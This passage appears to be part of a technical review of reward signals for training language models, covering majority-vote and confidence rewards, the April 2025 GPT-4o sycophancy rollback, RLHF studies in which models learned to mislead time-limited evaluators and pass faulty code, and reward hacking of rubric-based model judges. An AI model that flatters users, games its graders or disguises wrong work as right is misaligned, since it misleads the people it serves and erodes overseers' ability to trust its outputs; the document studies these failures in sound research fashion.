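Wilson and colleagues tested how much the pattern of the errors matters by scoring one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base in several ways. For each, they estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the update from correct marks:

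| How the marks went wrong | Share of marks wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flipped for the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| The same rule, applied to more answers | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same rule, applied to still more | 31.4% | −0.13 |

An estimated cosine can exceed 1 by chance, although a true cosine can't. With a fifth of the marks wrong, random errors left the direction intact, but errors that followed a rule nearly destroyed it. Rule-based errors in 9.7% of the marks did more harm than random errors in 20.4%. The rule rewards short wrong answers and penalizes long correct ones on every problem, so its errors all push the model towards shorter answers and add up as a signal would.

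The comparison leaves out problems on which every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, because correct marks then produce no update. Voting may still produce one, because if all of a model's attempts at a hard problem fail in different ways, the most frequent mistake gets a reward. When the researchers put such problems back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated cosine barely changed, at 0.985, but the part of the update that pointed in other directions grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the correct update. This is a reason for caution about voting on collections of very hard problems, where it would be most useful if it worked.

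Correct answers still produced a better model. On the whole of MATH-500, 20 steps of training on votes raised maj@64 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The gains on single attempts were much closer, at about 24 points for votes and 26 for correct answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give on its first try the answer it already gave most often. A larger batch didn't close the gap, and Wilson and colleagues don't know exactly what causes it. They found that errors from different training steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, so small errors may build up across steps even if they cancel within each batch.

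The researchers acknowledge other limits. They trained only one model, from a family that improves even with random rewards, for at most 26 steps and with two runs per reward. They also measured raw gradients, which the software that applies updates can reweight. The votes also had to come from the current version of the model. When the researchers used the original model's votes to mark a partly trained model's answers, the labels were nearly as accurate as those from current votes but gave only 63% of the correct push, compared with 98% for current votes.

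### Collapse

Training on majority votes tends to fail in longer runs. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems, rewarding it either for matching the majority vote or for matching the correct answer. At first the votes worked as well or better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model's answers increasingly agreed with each other but were wrong. The researchers tried many settings, and nearly all of them eventually failed. The most stable ones lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

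A majority vote can't detect this failure. If a model answered 7 to every question, its answers would all match and earn full reward. Because the error is the same on every problem, training on a batch would reinforce it instead of cancelling it out. Wilson and colleagues' runs were too short to reach this stage, since their model trained on less than a quarter of its problems in 26 steps. They expect trouble when a model returns to the same problems until its errors accumulate, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

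Shafayat and colleagues (2025) also saw early gains followed by collapse. Their results varied widely between models, according to approximate figures that Wilson and colleagues read off a chart. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 78% on MATH-500 whether it trained on its own majority votes or on correct answers. Qwen3-14B-Base started at 52% and reached 71% with votes and 86.5% with correct answers.

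Other methods reward the model's confidence instead of using votes, and they fail in stranger ways. A program can calculate confidence from the token probabilities. One method rewards the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give 0.00003, so the model learns to write very short answers. Another rewards low average entropy per token, which a model can achieve by repeating predictable text. Self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token an equal chance, lasted longer, as voting did. These rewards favour a certain style on every problem, the kind of shared error that Wilson and colleagues warn about.

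He and colleagues trained the model with a confidence reward on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's top answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its existing top answer, whether or not it was correct.

A stranger result came from six problems on which the attempt with the highest reward was usually wrong. Training on any one of them still led the model to solve two other problems it had been getting wrong. The researchers' choice of those two favoured this result, since the model's most confident attempts at them were mostly right. But the model can't have learned the answer to one problem from a wrong answer to another, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had.

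He and colleagues conclude that such rewards are safe mainly for short training on small sets of problems. They also suggest counting the steps before collapse to estimate how much a model will gain from training on correct answers, since this test takes little compute.

### Where the information came from

Random rewards contain no information about the correct answers, and a majority vote adds none beyond what is in the model's own attempts, because a program computes it from those attempts alone. Any real improvement must therefore come from the problems and from what the model had already learned, mostly in pretraining. That includes memorized solutions, a habit of working in code, and a tendency to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. People wrote much of the pretraining text, so their contribution has moved to an earlier stage of training.

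Learning can still happen without new information. A pupil who practises on fifty equations with no answer key may notice that subtracting first and then dividing gives her the same result every time, while her other methods give results that vary. She can then use that method on an equation she used to get wrong. A similar process would explain the 13 repaired majorities. It would also fit the vernier experiments, where people could improve without feedback if most of their answers were already right.

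The experimenters also supplied information. They chose problems the model could partly solve, and they noticed the collapse because they had answer keys for the tests. A developer without answers would have seen the reward rise and had no reason to stop training.

Training of this kind can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. If a railway moves all its trains 25 minutes earlier, a model trained on the old timetable will give times that are 25 minutes late, and the majority vote will be wrong on every question. More votes would only make the model more confident in the old times. A program can provide an outside check, even without having the answer. He and colleagues are more hopeful about problems whose solutions a program can test directly, such as integrals, which are hard to find but easy to check numerically. The equation can also be tested directly. Substituting 15 for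 x gives 50 instead of 20, so 15 is wrong however many of the ten attempts voted for it.

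## Human approval as the reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Substitution can't show whether a letter of condolence or a business plan is any good, so for such requests developers usually train models on what people approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. Approval can settle some questions, such as whether a letter sounds too formal to the person sending it. For other questions, approval is only a sign that the answer is right, and sometimes a misleading one.

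### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a pupil tells a language model that she solved 3x + 5 = 20 and got 15, and asks whether that is right. The model could correct her by telling her to divide by 3 as well, or it could say yes and congratulate her. Ten raters compare the two replies, and six of them, who don't check the algebra, prefer the compliment.

RLHF usually turns such choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes, as Liu and colleagues explain, that the probability of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

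P(compliment preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of compliment − reward of correction))

Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable. Here the formula has to give 0.6, so the difference between the rewards must be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 1.41 and 1 fit as well as 11.41 and 11. The fit depends on the raters' choices, not on whether the algebra is correct. If the raters had checked the sum and 95% had chosen the correction, the difference would have been 2.94 in the correction's favour. In practice, the reward model is a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, and developers fit it to thousands of comparisons.

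The formula for training on majority votes also applies to training on these rewards, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a general version of it to study agreement with false beliefs. With two possible replies it comes to

new odds of the compliment = old odds × e^(strength × reward difference)

where the strength is greater when the penalty for moving away from the starting point is weaker. If the model paid the compliment 20% of the time before training, then six raters in ten have this effect:

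| Strength of training | Share of compliments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Training can therefore turn a modest preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given question, agreement with a false belief rises exactly when the average of e^(strength × reward) is higher among the replies that agree than among those that don't. A few agreeing replies with very high rewards can be enough to cause the rise, even if most agreeing replies score badly.

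### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on May 2, 2025.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings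 had probably increased sycophancy further because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Neither account gives the weight of the new signal or the result of training without it, so how much it contributed to the problem is uncertain. A thumbs-up is also one user's rating of a single reply rather than a rater's choice between two, and OpenAI does not explain how it turned these ratings into rewards.

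Before the release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations of areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. The small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, although the company's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

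The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up will probably get more in a test, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' unease was vague, but it did not depend on user ratings.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT praised almost any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI says the model also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

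User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the problem, because the company was monitoring it at the time. Someone who complains that the model praises everything has noticed a pattern across many replies, while a thumbs-up records only one person's immediate reaction to one reply.

### Evaluators with a time limit

Flattery is fairly easy to notice once people look for it. It would be more worrying if training on approval taught a model to make wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions with known answers.

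In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

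The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one fitted to judgements on the same kind of task and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming. Their evaluators usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

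| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After | Change in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on similar tasks | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 |

Training the model for human approval raised its approval but barely changed its correctness. Evaluators then misjudged 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

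Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the question-answering set-up. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model saw only the first 482, which was usually too little to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the text. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could improve almost nothing except how persuasive the model's arguments were.

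Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using the full texts and a newer model, and accuracy rose along with the reward. When they shortened the texts again, accuracy was lower, but they did not see the original pattern of accuracy falling as the reward rose, so the shortened texts can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments. Wen and colleagues replied that shortening texts is common and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

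The criticism of the size of the effect on questions is convincing. The experiment is best read as showing what a model learns from approval when neither it nor the grader has access to the facts. The programming result is less affected, because the cuts removed text from only about 30% of the problem descriptions.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave users more considerations for their position than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. But agreement is a poor measure of sycophancy, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected the user or expressed doubt. To measure this, someone must first judge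 whether the user's claim is sound.

For each of three collections of human preferences, the study took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. But for unsound claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the preference for agreement depends heavily on who is asked and how.

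These figures weaken the simple explanation that raters want flattery. Training on their approval could still do harm, because raters who rightly reward agreement with correct claims may teach a model to agree with claims in general. This error recurs across prompts, so a larger batch would not average it out.

Some sycophancy also comes from earlier stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared versions of small open models from different stages of training, across five model families. Base models already leaned towards an answer that somebody suggested in the prompt, and more so if that person was a professor than an unreliable stranger. But most of them kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every later version they could compare gave way more often than its base model.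 In the Tülu 3 family, this tendency was strongest after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at each stage. Training on approval therefore doesn't always increase sycophancy.

Whether people prefer sycophantic models depends on what they are compared with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. The model also made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.4-mini answered factual questions correctly when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The model scored 81.9% when instructed to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when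 instructed to agree.

About 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of these versions. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The strongly agreeable version did not score significantly better than the ordinary one. Participants had little chance to notice the difference in factual accuracy because their tasks were mostly about opinions and wording. The same is true of many conversations that users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

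### Evidence or standard

If the pupil asks for short replies without exclamation marks and then dislikes a long, cheerful one, the reply is wrong for her largely because of her preference. But her pleasure at being told that 15 is correct doesn't make it correct. On a question of fact, approval is only evidence, and its reliability depends on how well the approver can tell right answers from wrong ones.

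The case against using human approval as the reward is strong for factual questions. People, like any imperfect verifier, can still teach a model something if they accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. But their error rates can change during training, because people who could spot the model's old mistakes may miss its new ones.

On matters of tone and taste, there is mostly no correct answer for raters to get wrong, but rewarding approval can still cause problems. Suppose six readers in ten like brief answers and four like detailed ones. If the model began by writing half of each, the formula above, at a strength of 10, would have it write briefly 98% of the time for everyone. This is a reason to ask each reader what they prefer, rather than to stop using human feedback. OpenAI made a similar point when it said that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users.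 People may also enjoy praise today and regret having listened to it next month, but then their later judgement corrects their earlier one. A user's preference is also only part of the standard for a letter of condolence, which has to suit the person who receives it too.

The two kinds of question are hard to separate in training because one reply often involves both. "What a lovely plan, you should quit your job" combines a friendly tone with advice that could be disastrous, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which the user liked. Rewarding tone can also affect accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others in which training models to be warm made them less accurate. In their own tests of 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This is a problem for personalisation, the natural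 remedy for differences in taste, though a user profile is different from a setting that lets users choose a tone.

### Would a checker have helped?

Verifiable rewards and human feedback complement each other, since programs can check facts while people judge the rest. Users' approval doesn't make an answer correct, but an answer key can't establish how warm a reply should be for a particular reader. Using both signals doesn't guarantee a good result, however. The GPT-4o update failed even though OpenAI already listed correctness and users' liking as separate rewards.

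The difficulty lies in combining them. Suppose training adds a score for correctness to a score for how much users like the reply, with weights that sum to 1. No program can check the second question below, so correctness adds nothing to either reply:

| Question and reply | Correctness | Liking | Total with 30% weight on liking | Total with 70% weight on liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is 15 right?" Correction | 1 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
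| "Is 15 right?" Compliment | 0 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| "Should I quit my job for this idea?" Caution | none | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| "Should I quit my job for this idea?" Encouragement | none | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

If a checker has enough weight in the reward, the reward will favor the correct answer to the equation. The checker can't score the job question, so even a small weight on user approval will favor encouragement unless another signal opposes it. Much of the behavior OpenAI described, such as validating doubts and urging impulsive actions, resembles the job question, so additional rewards for correct sums would probably not have prevented it.

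An automated check can also miss the same errors as a hurried person. Wen and colleagues used two easy tests as the reward for programming. This reward was verifiable, but the tests checked only what an evaluator short of time would check, and the model still became better at getting faulty code past the evaluators.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. To avoid punishing a model for agreeing with users who are right, a developer has to know which users are wrong, which requires a source of truth besides their approval. A program can check the equation. Judging advice about whether to quit a job is harder because nobody can check the outcome in advance, but it isn't simply a matter of taste, since the business may fail. Someone who knows about small businesses could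 still list what a good answer should mention, such as savings and likely customers, and training could reward a reply for covering those points even if the user would rather not hear them.

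## Rubrics and model judges for answers no program can check

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law" and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable. A sum with an answer key meets nearly all of them, but much of what people ask language models for does not. Suppose an American who has had all her tetanus shots, the last one seven years ago, steps on a dirty nail and asks whether she needs another. Advice for her and a novel compare like this:

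| Wei's condition | Advice about the nail | A novel |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Mostly, though American guidance recommends a booster after five years for a dirty wound and British guidance allows ten | Often not |
| Checking takes seconds | A doctor needs a minute or two, and it takes weeks to see whether the patient stays well | Reading it takes hours |
| A checker can handle many solutions at once | Not if the checker is a doctor | Not if the checker is a reader |
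| The check closely tracks quality | Fairly closely | Loosely, since sales, prizes and reviews often disagree |
| The check can rank solutions | Yes, by what each answer covers | Mainly according to one reader's taste |

A language model that grades answers, known as a model judge, can provide the speed and the scale, but it is much less clear that its grades reflect the quality of the answers. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand, such as by writing an answer key. For the nail, they could write a rubric, which is a list of what good advice should include.

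John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, disputes the intuition that checking is generally easier than producing. He thinks it comes from the problems that computer scientists call NP, which are roughly defined as those whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. Wei gives more everyday examples. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy, though anyone can propose one.

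People checking a colleague's work can avoid the hard cases in Wentworth's objection. If a checker can't tell whether a program stops, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one. A judge used in training can't do this because it has to score every answer, and training then favours whatever scored well, including answers the judge scored too highly. Wentworth's objection doesn't contradict Wei's law, which only covers tasks that are easy to check. But it is a reason not to assume that most valuable tasks are easy to check, or that a judge that works well on ordinary answers will keep working during training.

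### A rubric as a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train models on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions that came with reference answers. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) used each reference answer to write a rubric for that question alone, with an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the trained models' answers during training.

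The researchers turned the grades into a reward in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program computes

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

In the explicit version, essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake. An ordinary answer key is the simplest case, a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the key. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose weights.

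A small rubric for the nail question shows how the explicit version works. Suppose a model writes three answers. The brief one says only that she needs a booster, because the wound is dirty and more than five years have passed. The reassuring one tells her to wash the wound and watch for infection, but says that a tetanus shot protects for ten years regardless of the wound. The thorough one gives all the right advice but also tells her to take antibiotics left over from an old illness.

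| Criterion | Weight | Brief | Reassuring | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a booster (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says to wash the wound (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of infection (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that rust does not cause tetanus (optional) | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Avoids saying that a shot always protects for ten years (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
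| Reward | | 1.9/3.6 = 0.53 | 1.4/3.6 = 0.39 | 3.6/3.6 = 1.00 |

The rubric scores the brief answer above the reassuring one, whereas a single pass mark for meeting every criterion would fail both. But both score below the mean of 0.64, so GRPO gives the brief answer an advantage of −0.11 and the reassuring one −0.25, while the thorough answer gets +0.36. No criterion mentions antibiotics, so training reinforces the thorough answer's bad advice about them along with the rest of the answer.

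### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 answers per question. They tested it on HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The implicit version did better than training on a judge's 1–10 ratings without a rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond in relative terms. The gains in percentage points are much smaller.

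A separate experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations shows where the improvement came from:

| What the judge used during training | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

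A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points when used alone, and a rubric based on a reference added twelve. The paper claims that even its weakest rubric method significantly outperformed grading against a reference, but the scores were 32.0% and 31.7%, which does not support this. Two runs that seem to have used the same set-up scored 35.9% and 37.2%, so differences of about a point, including the one between rubrics written by people and by models, probably mean little.

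Fine-tuning the model on expert answers gave only 20.4%. In this experiment, at least, the experts' knowledge was more useful for grading attempts than as text to imitate. Someone still had to supply that knowledge, though a model could turn it into criteria.

Removing the pitfall criteria did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because the most important mistakes are hard for a model to anticipate when it writes a rubric.

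A more serious weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the main tests, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on both. The multiple-choice result largely avoids this problem because those questions have an answer key, but the gain there was much smaller.

Rubrics may also be useful where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning behind a correct final answer. It cites work in which checking answers for some questions and using rubrics for others worked better than either method alone.

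### Other ways to use a reference or a second model

Many questions have a definite answer that people can phrase in different ways. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, found that only 60.3% of the reference answers to their mathematics exam problems were single numbers or expressions that a program could easily match. Across a wider range of subjects, the figure was 45.4%. They therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model as a generative verifier. It reads the question, the reference answer and the last step of an attempt, then writes whether the attempt's answer matches the reference. The reward is either this verdict or, in a softer version, the probability the verifier assigns to a match.

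With the same training method and yes-or-no rewards, the verifier led to 63.0% accuracy in mathematics and 28.1% across subjects, compared with 58.5% and 26.3% for a simple matching rule. As the training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 problems, accuracy across subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. The rule accepted any attempt that contained the reference text, so a model could have earned rewards by listing several possible answers. This may have caused the drop, but so could the rule's rejection of correct paraphrases.

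In the final version of the work, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2026), the trained 7-billion-parameter model beats a model about ten times its size by 8.6 points. In the preprint's tests, the larger model also graded the answers, and the verifier had been trained on its verdicts. Its grades were probably reasonable, since it agreed closely with GPT-4o about which answers were correct, but the test was not fully independent of the training.

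A mathematical proof is harder to compare, because two correct proofs may share almost no text. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, avoid the comparison with a method called JEPO. The model writes some reasoning, and a program calculates how likely the model would then be to write the reference answer:

reward for the reasoning = log π(reference answer | question, reasoning)

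Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two lines of reasoning. After one, it gives the reference answer a probability of 0.5, and after the other, 0.05. The rewards are −0.69 and −3.00, so training favours the reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely. JEPO also trains the model to imitate the reference answer.

The aim is to raise the overall probability of the reference answer, which here is 0.275, with a logarithm of −1.29. The average reward is lower, at −1.84. By Jensen's inequality, which gives the method part of its name, the average of the logarithms can never be higher than the logarithm of the average. An improved version averages the probabilities over several attempts before taking the logarithm, which brings the average reward closer to the logarithm of the overall probability and worked better in practice.

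On ordinary competition problems, JEPO did about as well as training with a program that checks answers. Tang and colleagues then used a harder collection, where at least 40% of the answers were ones the program could not check. In a test that also used a model judge, JEPO did slightly better there than training with the program, especially on the problems the program could not check.

The evaluation on proofs measured only how likely the trained model was to produce the reference proof, which is weak evidence that it had become better at proving things. On the harder collection, training with the checker made answers more accurate without making the reference answers more likely, so one can improve without the other. JEPO would also give little reward to reasoning that led to a correct proof different from the reference.

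Cross-model entropy doesn't need a reference answer. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward each token of an answer with the log-probability that a second model assigns to it. This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, applied to text that the first model wrote. Training therefore favours answers that are likely under the second model. They argue that this avoids a weakness of majority voting, in which a model can earn rewards just by giving the same answer repeatedly.

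Two model judges compared the trained models with the same models before training. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. One experiment with a half-billion-parameter model varied the second model. With the best second model, the trained model won 70.0% of the comparisons. It still won 55.8% when the second model had random parameters, so some of the gain must have come from something other than what the second model had learned.

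Gorbett and Shirazi also say that their method matches training on preferences, but their model won only 44% of the comparisons with a model trained that way. One answer they present as an improvement, about whether Facebook changed its name, begins with "No" and then says that the platform is now known as Meta.

A larger problem is that models can assign a high probability to a false answer. If both models learned from an old railway timetable, both will probably rate its outdated departure time of 22:15 as likely. The researchers acknowledge that training could merely pull a model towards the second model's style. They saw no sign of this, but they only trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and ran no long experiments.

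### Judging an agent by its last screenshot

Some tasks have a clear result that is still awkward for a program to check. An agent that operates a computer through its screen might have to change a setting or rename a file, and each application would need its own test. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) instead give only the instruction and the final screenshot to a model that can read images, and it decides whether the agent completed the task.

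This judge made many mistakes. On Linux, it accepted about 48% of successful attempts and 25% of unsuccessful ones. The difference, which is the quantity J from Rad and colleagues' theory of imperfect verifiers, was only 0.23. Sumyk and Kosovan correct the rewards with

corrected reward = (verdict − share of failures accepted) / J

where the verdict is 1 or 0. On Linux, a "completed" verdict becomes about +3.3 and a "not completed" verdict about −1.1. With these values, a successful attempt earns 1 on average and a failed one earns 0. The error rates come from a separate set of tasks with known outcomes, so the method still needs some reliable labels.

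The agents improved with both kinds of reward:

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge's verdicts | Corrected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

These are success rates for agents trained separately for each operating system. The agents learned even from such an unreliable judge, which is encouraging and consistent with the theory, since J was above zero. The benefit of the correction is harder to explain, because it applies the same conversion to every verdict on a given system and so cannot show which verdicts are wrong. The extra gains may come from the size of the updates, the way the training method discounts rewards in longer attempts, or chance.

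The original correction will also become too generous if training leads the agent to produce more screens that only look finished.

### What models learn from a lenient judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A bias that raises every answer's score equally does little harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. Bias becomes a problem when it favours certain answers, such as longer or more flattering ones, because a model can learn to write those. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects reward hacking by checking whether the training judge's scores rise while a stronger judge's scores fall, which a fixed bias in either judge can't explain.

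Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this develops. They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then counted how many of these credits a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected:

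| Subject | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was therefore false, at least by the panel's standard. HealthBench scores support this, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the model's score was still rising when training ended. Larger models trained with the weak judge in medicine showed the same pattern.

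The judges made three kinds of mistakes. In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a point that was only close to the required one. In the nail example, a lenient judge might credit "keep tetanus in mind" as a recommendation to get a booster. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in similar proportions for both.

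Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, so some of their reported gains on HealthBench may have come from its leniency. Their experiments don't show how much.

A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. After a model received medical training with that judge, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when following the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without them. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more false claims. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

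The thorough answer about the nail shows how this can happen even with a perfect judge. A rubric can list five things an answer should say, but it can't list everything the answer should leave out. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on checking whether a claim was true or on avoiding something undesirable. The researchers caution that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. They ran each experiment only once, and no person judged whether the trained model's answers had become worse overall.

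One remedy is to add criteria against tricks that fool the judge. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, Yun He and others proposed this in 2025 after finding that models learned to add long assessments of their own answers. Another remedy is to use a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' own experiments, this reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the strong judge costs much more to run, which is one reason developers use weak ones.

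They also found a way to tell when to stop training. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. As long as training is teaching the model to do what the rubric describes, those answers become more likely. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

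*Rubric Dropout* proposes hiding a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a model to learn the weaknesses of one fixed list. Hiding criteria can't supply a missing one, such as a warning against leftover antibiotics. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training, which could help with missing criteria if the repair process covers the mistake.

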